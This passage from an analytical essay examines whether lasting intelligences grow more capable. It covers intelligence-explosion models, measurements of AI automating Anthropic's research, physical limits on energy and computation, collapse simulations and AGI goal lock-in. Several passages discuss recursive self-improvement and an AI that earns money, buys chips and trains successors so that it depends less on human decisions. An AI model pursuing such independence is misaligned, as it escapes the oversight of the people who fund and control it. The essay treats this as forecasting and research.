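where c is another constant. The outcome now depends on whether l + p is above or below 1. The table shows what happens if knowledge starts out growing at 10% a year.

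| l + p | Time for the first doubling | Time for the tenth doubling | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.4 years | 25.9 years | Growth keeps slowing |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | Exponential growth |
| 1.2 | 6.5 years | 1.9 years | Infinite after 50 years |

In general, if q is l + p and the initial growth rate is g, knowledge in the equation becomes infinite after 1/((q − 1)g) years when q is above 1. Since nothing real becomes infinite, a q above 1 means that growth speeds up until something the equation leaves out, such as energy, materials or the time an experiment takes, begins to limit it. Over the first doubling, the three cases are almost impossible to tell apart.

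In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of the third kind to estimates of the world's population over the previous two thousand years. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade, and on that date there were a little over eight billion people. Growth slowed because people had fewer children as they became richer and better educated, not because they ran out of food. Extra knowledge therefore no longer produced many extra people. Researchers have fitted similar equations to the growth of cities.

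Research effort (S) need not grow in proportion to knowledge (A). If each doubling of knowledge multiplies research effort by 2^m, the growth rate of knowledge keeps rising when lm + p is above 1. For farmers, m depended on how many extra children survived when food was plentiful. For AI systems that do research, it depends on how much more research the same computers can do after an improvement, and there is no wait for new researchers to grow up.

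### The argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated this idea on a blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk.

Yudkowsky argued that people had spent centuries improving their tools without improving the brains that used them. But if an AI could rewrite its own code, each improvement would make it better at finding the next. A single project's AI might go from well below human ability to far above it in weeks or even hours, before anyone else could catch up.

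Hanson also thought growth could become much faster. He estimated that the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years among foragers, every thousand years among farmers and every fifteen years in industrial times. He thought the next change might cut the doubling time to weeks or months. But he expected the whole economy to speed up together, because he saw intelligence as many separate skills and tools. A firm that improved one of them would still need thousands of others from its suppliers and rivals, who would soon copy the improvement.

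One of Hanson's examples was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In the 1960s Engelbart's team used its own software to build better software, hoping each round would speed up the next. The tools were far ahead of their time, but the team never overtook the rest of the industry. Yudkowsky answered that this loop was too weak to test his view, because the tools did not make the people using them more intelligent.

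The dispute is partly about whether AI research can pass the threshold and partly about whether that would happen inside one project. Hanson could be right about the second question even if there were runaway growth. The first question matters more for the claim about lasting intelligences, because a civilisation that shares its improvements becomes more capable just as surely as one dominated by a single machine.

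### How much AI research AI systems do

AI companies can now measure some of this loop. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measurements, including how much AI research and development AI itself performs. Anthropic's model, Claude, reportedly led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). In February the figure was below 1%.

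A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic calculated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. The company sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July into categories. Claude studied how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leading" means that the AI does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, but none of it was fully autonomous.

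These ratings came from the company's own model, and a share of tasks doesn't translate directly into speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because AI also speeds up the work it doesn't lead, or smaller if people have to spend a long time checking the results.

The amount of code Anthropic produces is no better a measure of research. Its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation group METR, calculated that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled how much an Anthropic researcher could get done. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

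METR investigated whether AI was speeding up the improvement of Anthropic's models. Its staff worked inside the company for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR concluded that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

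The estimate rests largely on an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The figure was 1.4 when other developers' models were included. Readers also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Still, METR is an outside group with no obvious reason to exaggerate, and its result points in the same direction as Anthropic's own figures.

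People still made the most important contributions to training new models. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to this work on its own, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

### Choosing what to try

A researcher who writes code ten times as fast but chooses useless experiments will not learn much. AI researchers call the ability to choose well "research taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of it on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting data for training a model. The AI under test designed each experiment and interpreted the results, while another AI, the same one in every trial, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single specialised chip. Twenty-four human experts also worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem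 served as the baseline.

They measured taste by how little computing time a model needed. A model that matched the best expert's score in half the time would be rated 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rating, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' ratings had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the final results improved much more steadily. Measured against the human experts, and regardless of computing time, it doubled about every 14.6 months from 2023 to 2026. The newest models therefore reach a given result much sooner, but their final results aren't improving any faster than before. If discoveries get harder, the quality of the final results may matter more than speed in the long run, because a civilisation that has made the easy discoveries needs researchers who can get further.

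Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and results that are easy to check. Much research isn't like that, and it may take years to find out that a problem was a poor choice. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. The model Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other people. With only 92 pairs of proposals, 60% is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing.

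Models do better at choosing the next step in a project already under way. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that compared Claude's choices with those of human researchers at difficult points in real work. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

### Whether the loop will speed up or slow down

The pace of research can double without a runaway. If a new tool makes every researcher twice as productive, the pace doubles at once, but it then begins to slow again if l + p is below 1. The future of AI research therefore depends more on the returns to research effort than on how much AI has already sped up that research.

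*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) studies these returns with the number of people and the amount of hardware held fixed. Better AI adds to research capacity by using computers more efficiently and by taking over tasks that only people could do before. In the long run, the slower of the two determines m, because extra computing helps little while research is waiting for a person to finish a task. Growth then runs away if lm is greater than 1 − p. Some easy gains are already gone, according to the paper, such as removing duplicated text from training data and balancing a model's size against the amount of data.

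When m is 1, the condition becomes r > 1, where r = l/(1 − p). Here r is roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort put into it doubles. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, who study the effects of advanced AI, ran their model with values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2. That range allows for both a steady slowdown in progress and a rapid acceleration.

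*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains why more data may not narrow it much. Researchers estimated r from years in which computing power was also growing rapidly, so they may have credited software with gains that came from hardware. Some improvements also work only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when developers train with a lot of computing power than when they use little. If the supply of chips stopped growing, r would probably be lower than past data suggest.

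A shortage of computing power could also slow research directly, because AI researchers need computing power to run experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used a decade of data from four AI companies to estimate whether extra researchers can make up for such a shortage. One way of fitting the data suggested that they can, but the result reversed when the analysis accounted for experiments on the latest models needing more computing power as those models grow. Researchers might get around the shortage by learning more from small experiments, making experiments more efficient or relying more on theory.

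Estimates of how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace vary just as widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about five times as fast, and says that the AI Futures Project's model implies about eight times. Anthropic's statement implied about forty times. If working faster counts as extra research effort, these figures correspond to values of l of about 0.43, 0.33 and 0.19. If AI research also had the same p as computer chips, 0.8, and S grew in proportion to A, the first two values would lead to a runaway and the third would fall just short. Nobody knows whether that p applies to AI software, but the example shows how much the outcome depends on numbers that experts can only guess.

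Some readers of METR's assessment now expect a runaway soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn put their own trend into the AI Futures Project's model. The model's probability that better taste alone would cause a runaway rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

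These forecasts deserve to be taken seriously, but they all extend a trend that is about a year old. Computing power for AI kept growing over that year, even if no faster than before, and growth in hardware can sustain progress when the returns to software research alone are too low to do so. A better test would be to hold a company's chips and staff constant and see whether its models kept improving at an increasing rate. No company has tried this for long enough to tell.

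### What keeps the lineage going

No single mind has lasted through this growth. Developers replace each model within months, and the next one usually learns from a new round of training instead of continuing from the old one's memories. Developers mostly carry over code, data, research results and the experience of their staff. This is some evidence that lineages can become more capable, but very little evidence that an individual intelligence will do so if it survives.

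The lineage also depends on people who pay for it. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which buys the computing power for still better models. By Todd's figures, the leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Investors add money beyond what the companies have earned so far. In the production function, S therefore grows with A partly because customers and investors want it to, just as population once grew with knowledge because people had large families.

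That link could weaken even with plenty left to discover. Customers might find existing models good enough, investors might expect smaller profits, and companies or governments might choose to slow down. An AI that could earn money, buy chips and train its own successors would depend less on these decisions. The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which AI is fully self-improving and only computing power limits the pace.

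Even that lineage would need someone or something to make its chips. The most advanced chips require machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, currently builds, with parts from thousands of suppliers. Much of what ASML's engineers know is not written down, so no model could learn it from text alone. If those engineers stopped working before AI systems had learned their craft, perfect copies of a model's files would not keep it running once the existing chips wore out.

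## Physical limits and collapse

Human and machine researchers both need energy and materials, and their use of these can't keep growing by a fixed percentage forever. If humanity's power use grew by 1% a year, it would match the Sun's output in about 3,100 years, much as Kardashev estimated, and the whole Milky Way's about 2,500 years later. Humanity couldn't reach most of the galaxy's stars by then, because even light takes about 100,000 years to cross it. If the mass of the world's buildings, roads and machines grew at the same rate, it would exceed that of all the atoms in the observable universe in less than 9,000 years.

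### How fast a civilisation can spread

A civilisation that expands through space keeps finding new energy and matter, but at a falling percentage rate. If its frontier moves outward at a fixed top speed v, then after t years it has reached a volume of

V = (4/3)π(vt)³.

Dividing the yearly increase in V by V gives a growth rate of 3/t. The speed cancels out, so the rate is the same for slow ships and ships close to the speed of light. The volume grows by 10% a year after 30 years, 1% after 300 and 0.0003% after a million. If energy and matter are spread fairly evenly through space, the supply of both grows no faster than the volume.

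*Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (Mullan and Haqq-Misra, 2018) uses the same arithmetic to calculate how far a growing population could spread before its frontier would have to move at the speed of light. If people need space in proportion to their numbers, the frontier has to keep accelerating. At 2% annual growth, it reaches the speed of light about 150 light-years from home. At 0.87 to 1.23%, it does so at roughly 230 to 330 light-years, still a tiny part of the galaxy.

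Dutil and Dumas (2007), in *Sustainability*, conclude from similar calculations that a civilisation must stop growing after a few hundred years at most. This conclusion is too strong, because a civilisation must give up a rate like 2% a year but can keep growing more slowly. If its energy use grew by an average of 0.003% a year, it would reach the Sun's output in a million years and use 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity does today.

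### Waste heat

A civilisation that stays on its planet meets a limit much sooner, because nearly all the energy it uses ends up as heat. The planet can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and it must get warmer to radiate more. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate how much warmer. If T is the planet's temperature on the absolute scale, S is the sunlight reaching it, A is the fraction it reflects and Q is the waste heat per square metre, then

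ΔT/T = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1.

Q is about 0.04 watts per square metre on Earth today, whereas greenhouse gases add about 2.7. The table shows the equation's results for three levels of warming. It starts from present energy use and leaves out warming from greenhouse gases.

| Warming | Likely effect | Waste heat (watts) | Time at 1% a year | Time at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | Possible collapse of biodiversity | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 630 years | 320 years |
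| 12 °C | Much of the planet too hot for mammals | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 710 years | 360 years |
| 42 °C | Planet begins to lose its water | 8.8 × 10¹⁶ | 850 years | 430 years |

Balbi and Lingam find that exponential growth of about 1% a year makes an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly a thousand years after that growth begins. Better engineering hardly changes this, since cutting waste heat to a tenth would delay each date in the 1% column by only about 230 years.

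Mullan and Haqq-Misra use the 12 °C threshold and also arrive at 2.2 × 10¹⁶ watts, about 12% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. At 2% growth, humanity would reach that level by 2370. They were updating a 1975 paper by the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner, who assumed 7% growth because Western economies were then growing unusually fast. At that rate, humanity would have reached the same threshold before 2100, centuries earlier.

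Solar power adds less heat, because most of the sunlight that falls on a panel would have warmed the planet anyway. Only the part that the ground or clouds would have reflected, about 30%, is extra. With perfect panels, the 12 °C limit rises to about 6.9 × 10¹⁶ watts, which would take another 60 years to reach at 2% growth. A civilisation could also use mirrors to keep sunlight out, but even if it blocked all sunlight, it could release only about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of its own heat before the planet became warmer than it is now.

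Balbi and Lingam put the highest level a planet-bound civilisation can reach at 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale. This looks like a unit error. A level of 0.9 corresponds to 10¹⁵ watts, or about 2 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, which is less than greenhouse gases already add. The thresholds in the table correspond to levels between 1.0 and 1.1.

*The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026) calculates that if energy use kept growing at 2.3% a year, the oceans would boil in about 414 years, and that a superintelligence could bring this forward to about 26 years after its invention. The second figure requires energy use to double roughly every two years until it is about 12,000 times today's level. Long before the oceans boiled, the heat would kill the economy's customers and ruin its factories, so the calculation is better read as a reason why such a boom could not stay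 on Earth and keep using energy in proportion to its output.

Balbi and Lingam describe three possible outcomes for a civilisation whose energy use keeps growing: it dies out, its energy use levels off, or it moves the industry that produces the most heat into space. The third could take too long, since they estimate that making another planet habitable with present abilities could take up to 100,000 years. But orbiting power stations and factories don't need a habitable planet, so a civilisation could start moving its industry much earlier.

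### What sixty years of data can rule out

Gurovich's statistical test of world energy use rejected 1% growth but could not distinguish a 2% growth curve from a straight line. The line fitted slightly better, by 5.5 points on a standard score for comparing models, but the uncertainty in that difference was about 18 points. Gurovich argues that energy use would not reach the Sun's output on either path, because linear growth would take far too long and waste heat would end exponential growth first.

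The second half of this argument doesn't work. Nobody could use the Sun's full output on a planet, so a civilisation that came close to using it would already have moved most of its energy use into space, where the planetary limit doesn't apply. Gurovich also treats the falls in energy use in 2009 and 2020 as evidence against any law of steady growth. They refute a law that energy use rises every year, but a 2% trend with ordinary ups and downs would include some falls.

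The more useful finding is that good and bad years cluster. The correlation between one year's growth and the next is 0.35, so sixty years of data contain less information than sixty independent measurements would. Any long extrapolation is therefore even less certain than it looks.

Gurovich thinks power is the wrong measure because it ignores what people do with the energy. The paper proposes dividing the world's energy use by the rate at which the Bitcoin network performs its calculations. This ratio fell by 14 orders of magnitude between 2009 and 2024, although energy use rose by only about 30%. But it fell mostly because people built far more mining machines, and better ones. If they built another million, the ratio would fall further without making civilisation more capable. Physics sets firmer limits on what a civilisation can compute with a given amount of energy or matter.

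### The limits of computation

Landauer's limit is the least heat that a computer must release when it erases one bit. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reviews the theory behind it. Bremermann's limit is the fastest rate at which a given mass can process information, and Bekenstein's is the most information that a given amount of energy can hold within a given radius. Present machines are far from all three limits, though the figures for their speed and storage are rough.

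| Limit | Value | Present machines |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased | about 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per arithmetic operation |
| Bremermann | about 10⁵⁰ bits per second for 1 kg | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second |
| Bekenstein | 2.6 × 10⁴² bits for 1 kg within 10 cm | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ bits |

The energy figure for present machines comes from *Evolutionary design of thermodynamic logic gates and their heat emission* (2026), which puts a single operation in ordinary digital arithmetic at more than 10⁸ kT. Each operation involves many smaller steps that each erase bits, so the gap per bit is narrower than the table suggests. Running the machine more slowly isn't enough to close the gap. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) reports that the cells in a common type of computer memory don't reach Landauer's limit even with effectively unlimited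 time to erase a bit, because a cell isn't in equilibrium when erasure begins.

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that could run its steps backwards and erased nothing could in principle use much less energy. The limit also falls with temperature, so at 3 degrees above absolute zero, a joule could erase a hundred times as many bits as at room temperature.

*Modified Planck units* (2017) questions Bremermann's limit because it seems to give a one-kilogram computer only 10⁻⁵⁰ seconds for each operation, far less than the Planck time, below which present theories of space and time stop making sense. But the operations can happen at the same time. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd describes a one-kilogram, one-litre computer that performs 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second on about 10³¹ bits. Each bit changes only about 10¹⁹ times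 a second, but all the bits change at once. The machine would have a temperature of about a billion degrees and would resemble a small piece of the Big Bang.

Lloyd's computer also stores far less than Bekenstein's limit allows. According to *Computational capacity of the universe*, only black holes reach that limit, so the limit is little help in estimating what an engineer could build.

Even gaps this wide would close fairly quickly under exponential growth. If the energy efficiency of computers doubled every three years, a gap of 10⁸ would close in about 80 years. If speed grew by 1% a year, a gap of 10³⁵ would close in about 8,100 years. After that, a civilisation could compute more only by finding more matter or energy, and its growth would again be at most cubic.

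### What can improve after energy use levels off

A ceiling on energy doesn't stop a civilisation from becoming more capable. If it kept using 1.9 × 10¹³ watts but made its computers a million times more efficient, it could do a million times as much thinking. *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, the 2025 paper that treats the Kardashev scale as a limit on starlight, suggests that a technology such as general AI might raise efficiency so quickly that a civilisation could keep developing without an ever-growing supply of energy.

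Efficiency has its own limit, but knowledge can keep growing after efficiency reaches it. A fixed number of researchers with fixed computing power can still make discoveries, though more and more slowly. Given a billion years, they could finish calculations that a faster but shorter-lived civilisation would not have time to complete. But a fixed amount of matter can hold only so many bits, so their memory would eventually fill up, and they would then have to erase something old to keep anything new.

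The limit on energy from starlight may not be final either. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* discusses hypothetical "stellivores", living or technological systems that would pull matter off a star and get energy from it much faster than the star gives off light. This would raise the limit a great deal, but exponential growth still couldn't continue indefinitely. A civilisation that had reached the Sun's output and kept growing at 1% a year would use up the Sun's entire mass in about 2,600 years, even if it could convert all of it to energy.

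### Cities that have to keep innovating

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, suggest that a civilisation may break down before it gets near any of these ceilings, because of the way it grows. They start from a 2007 study of cities by Luís Bettencourt and four colleagues. People in larger cities earn more, patent more, commit more crimes and even walk faster. Many of a city's totals rise with its population N roughly as N^b, with b about 1.2, so a city twice as large produces about 2.3 times as much. Bettencourt and colleagues turned this into an equation for growth:

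dN/dt = (Y/E)N^b − (R/E)N.

Here YNᵇ is the amount of resources the city produces, R is the amount needed to maintain one person and E is the amount needed to add another. If b is 1, the population grows or shrinks at a constant percentage rate. If b is above 1, each person in a bigger city produces more, which leaves more for growth, so the percentage growth rate rises with the population.

Suppose b is 1.2, maintenance takes negligible resources and the first doubling takes 35 years. Each later doubling then takes 87% as long as the one before. The population and its demand for resources would become infinite after about 270 years, just as knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time when l + p is above 1, but a real city would reach a crisis first.

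An innovation, such as a new source of food or energy, can put off the crisis by changing the conditions. But if b stays above 1, the city is soon heading for another. The time before the next crisis is proportional to 1/N^(b − 1). With b at 1.2, a population a hundred times larger has 1/100^0.2 of the time, or about 40%. If the first innovation gave the city 100 years, one made after a hundredfold increase in population would give it about 40, and one after another hundredfold increase would give it about 16.

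Wong and Bartlett conjecture that a planet connected by the internet behaves like one enormous city. It would need innovations to prevent collapse at shorter and shorter intervals, until the next was needed sooner than anyone could produce it. They call the collapse or decline that follows "asymptotic burnout". The alternative is "homeostatic awakening", in which a civilisation sees where it is heading early enough to reorganise itself around stability and well-being. They give the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals as a small example of such a change.

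Wong and Bartlett also say that if b is between 1 and 2, the intervals add up to infinity, so a civilisation that never missed a rescue could go on forever. That holds if the population grows by the same number of people each cycle. If it multiplies by the same factor each cycle, the intervals add up to a finite total for any b above 1. With tenfold growth per cycle, b at 1.2 and a first interval of 100 years, the civilisation runs out of time after about 270 years, however inventive it is. Taken literally, the equation can therefore set a stricter limit than Wong and Bartlett realise.

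### From one city to a whole planet

The step from cities to a civilisation is the weakest part of the argument, and Wong and Bartlett present it as a hypothesis for which there is no evidence yet. A city can grow by attracting people from elsewhere, which a planet can't do. The exponent also comes mostly from comparing large and small cities at about the same date, so it may not describe how a single city changes as it grows, still less how the whole world does.

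The exponent b also varies from one quantity to another. Wong and Bartlett note that road surface, electrical cable and the number of petrol stations all rise more slowly than population. Estimates of b for other quantities depend partly on where researchers draw a city's boundary. This matters because the forecast of infinite demand depends on b being greater than 1.

World population is a fairly direct test of the equation. In the early 1970s there were about 3.7 billion people, and the population was growing by 2% a year. It has since more than doubled. With b at 1.2, the growth rate should have risen by at least 17%, but it has fallen to about 0.9%. The equation assumes that people use their surplus to have more children, but richer people have had fewer. In most of the projections that Mullan and Haqq-Misra collected in 2018, the population peaks at 10 to 20 billion and then levels off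 or declines.

Energy use shows no sign of runaway growth either. By Mullan and Haqq-Misra's figures, it grew by about 2.6% a year from 1850 to 2015, but by only about 2.0% a year after 1975, when cheap communication was supposed to be making the world function like a single city.

The equation might describe machines better than people. Wong and Bartlett suggest that if exchanges between artificial agents came to dominate, b could rise, perhaps even above 2. AI agents also have no reason to copy themselves less as they get richer, and their owners may well spend the profits on running more of them. A population of agents could therefore reinvest its surplus in growth, as the equation assumes. It would still need chips and electricity, but a shortage of either might slow its growth without destroying anything, and a missed innovation that only ends growth does not count as burnout.

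### Collapse and recovery

A civilisation that collapses may also recover, perhaps many times. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in another paper titled *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulate this for the ten scenarios described earlier of Earth's next thousand years. In their model, technology improves by a fixed amount each year while the civilisation uses up a stock of resources. The civilisation collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. It then loses part of its technology and lies dormant for decades, until part of the original stock becomes available again and growth resumes.

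They ran each scenario 200 times and measured the share of the thousand years in which the civilisation was active. That share ranged from 38% to 100%. Three scenarios avoided collapse in most or all runs, and the other seven collapsed in every run.

In "Living with the Land", the scenario with the lowest share of active time, the civilisation starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it first collapses after 240 years. It is then dormant for a century before recovering 10% of its original stock, which lasts 24 years. This cycle repeats for the rest of the thousand years. If the civilisation recovered 80% of the stock each time, it would be active for 70% of the thousand years. If it still recovered only 10% but used resources half as fast, it would be active for about 62%.

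How fast a civilisation depletes its resources and what fraction of them it recovers mattered most in every scenario that collapsed except "Sword of Damocles", a high-technology society in which the yearly risk of disaster mattered most. Often, a small change near a threshold made a civilisation active for much more of the time. Blanco and colleagues suggest that seed banks and stores of basic knowledge could raise the fraction recovered, and that recycling and renewable energy could slow depletion.

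Blanco and colleagues chose these values to fit the stories behind the scenarios rather than measuring them. They conclude that a civilisation's fate depends less on luck than on design, but much of that result follows from their assumptions. The two scenarios that never collapsed had no depletion and no risk of disaster, so they could not have collapsed. The model also leaves out the effect of technology on resources. For example, a society that learned to use solar power would not have to collapse when its coal ran out.

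The share of technology that survives a collapse had a negligible effect on the results because Blanco and colleagues counted a civilisation as active whenever it had resources left, however little it could do with them. But that share may be the most important number in the model for whether lasting intelligences grow more capable. In "Living with the Land", the civilisation's technology starts at 1 and peaks at 2.44 just before the first collapse. Only 20% of it survives each collapse, and the next 24 years of activity add back 0.144 units. By the end of the millennium, the civilisation has survived seven collapses, but its technology peaks at only about 0.18, so it has become much less capable.

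More generally, if each active period adds an amount g and a fraction c survives each collapse, the peaks settle at g/(1 − c). If 90% survived instead of 20%, they would settle at 1.44. Repeated collapse therefore limits technology that grows by fixed amounts, however long the civilisation lasts. Technology that grows by a percentage can exceed that limit if it more than makes up its losses each time. After losing 80%, it would have to grow more than fivefold before the next collapse, which takes about 81 years at 2% a year.

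The model also assumes that every collapse ends in recovery. As in Bostrom's cycles, even a small chance that each collapse is final adds up. If that chance were 5%, a civilisation that collapsed seven times every thousand years would have about a 3% chance of lasting ten thousand years.

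## Staying the same by design

An intelligence might reach a level that suits it and choose to stay there, neither growing nor collapsing. Wong and Bartlett's homeostatic awakening is an example of this choice. If such an intelligence could last a million years, it would be a clear exception to the claim that survival brings growth.

### The arithmetic of survival

If an intelligence has a probability p of dying out each year, its chance of lasting n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an even chance of lasting a million years, p has to average about 7 in 10 million, and for a billion years, about 7 in 10 billion. A single crisis with a 50% chance of wiping it out carries as much risk as a million years at 7 in 10 million.

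Humanity's record is too short to show that its own risk is this low. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction had been 1 in 100,000, they would have had only a 5% chance of lasting that long, so the natural risk was probably lower. But a yearly risk of 1 in 500,000 fits the record well, and at that rate humans would have only about a 14% chance of lasting another million years.

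Capability can lower the risk. If impacts large enough to bring down a civilisation happen every 300,000 years, as Dick supposed, a civilisation without defences has about a 4% chance of avoiding one for a million years. To have an even chance of surviving that long, it would have to deflect or withstand about four in five, assuming it faced no other danger. After that, it wouldn't have to keep improving its defences, because asteroids don't become harder to deflect.

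Copies can do the same job with much less skill. Suppose an intelligence has copies at five separate sites, each with a 10% chance of destruction per century, and the survivors rebuild whatever was lost before the next century begins. The chance of losing all five in the same century is 1 in 100,000, so the intelligence has about a 90% chance of lasting a million years. A single site would last about a thousand years on average. But this assumes the sites fail independently. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of something that destroys them all, such as a war or a flaw in their shared software, no number of copies can raise the chance of lasting a million years above 37%.

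An intelligence could also move somewhere quiet. Some microbes live in deep seafloor mud, where little disturbs them, and may divide only once in centuries. A small red star flares violently when young, but then shines steadily for hundreds of billions of years or more, far longer than Earth will stay habitable. Moving to such a star would take far more capability than humanity has, though staying there might take much less.

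### A world without rivals

Rivals are harder to plan for than asteroids, because they can improve. A singleton has no rivals, so it could stop growing without being overtaken. Bostrom argues that to last, it would also have to arrange its internal affairs so that nobody could overturn its constitution. It might be a world democracy, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a permanent alliance of leading powers or even a moral code that enough people enforced.

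A singleton could prevent internal challenges by stopping dangerous types of agent from ever arising. Bostrom thinks this could require a completely static society that bans enhancement, individual experiments and social reorganisation. He considers this "fossilized world" undesirable and prefers to change the incentives. For example, a singleton could tax uploads that outsource their abilities and subsidise those that keep them. It could then allow new ideas and ways of life, because it would keep the power to intervene if one of them threatened the constitution. A singleton without rivals could therefore stop developing, but the lack of rivals does not make this likely.

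Colonies are a further difficulty, since a government can't quickly correct a rebellion a thousand light-years away. Bostrom suggests giving all colonists a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws, including one requiring them to pass on that desire. As technology improved, stricter checks would push the chance of defection toward zero.

That may not be enough, because the number of colonies would grow too. If each wave of colonies is ten times as large as the last and each colony is half as likely to defect, the expected number of defectors still grows fivefold from one wave to the next. To keep the total small, the chance per colony has to fall more than tenfold with each wave. Bostrom also suggests delaying expansion until the singleton has the technology to control its colonies. A singleton that cared most about stability, and never became confident of that control, would have a good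 reason not to expand.

### Keeping the same goals

Human institutions change partly because their members die, forget things and choose successors who disagree with them. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any mental work people can) could avoid this and pursue the same goals for millions of years, perhaps trillions. Lock-in is a state in which goals or institutions stay fixed for that long.

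Storing the goals is the easy part. Suppose a description of them takes up a billion bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. A single copy would pick up about a thousand errors in the first year. If the institution keeps seven copies and corrects each bit every year by majority vote, an error survives only when the same bit flips in at least four copies within a year. The chance of even one lasting error in a billion years would then be about 1 in 30,000.

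Even a perfectly preserved text can become hard to interpret. The institution could instead store whole minds, such as digital copies of its founders, restart them to rule on new cases, and reset them afterwards to keep their values from drifting. But a founder restored after a million years may not understand the case, and explaining it could change the founder's values, just as studying hydrology could change what someone wanted for a river spirit. This problem is smaller if the institution discourages new discoveries, so goals are easiest to keep fixed when little else changes.

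The proposal also depends on AI that reliably does what its founders intend. Majority votes correct errors that affect copies independently, but not a misunderstanding built into every copy. Overseers with different designs would be less likely to share a flaw. But they would also disagree more often, and selection could act on the differences among them.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. An equally advanced civilisation from elsewhere could still defeat it. Natural processes could also disrupt it, since stars burn out and cosmic expansion will eventually cut distant galaxies off from one another. The separated parts might keep the same goals, but they would no longer have a single decision-maker.

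Holden Karnofsky's earlier argument that this century could shape the very long-term future relied on lock-in. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called lock-in one of the weakest parts of that argument and his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He could then cite only informal notes by Riedel. The 2022 report is much more thorough, but nobody has run even a small institution of this kind for long enough to test its claims.

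### How much intelligence a standstill takes

The 2026 essay on orthogonality predicts that even a singleton would go on needing intelligence, because keeping a world unchanged is hard. Whether the singleton would need more and more intelligence depends on the threats it faces.

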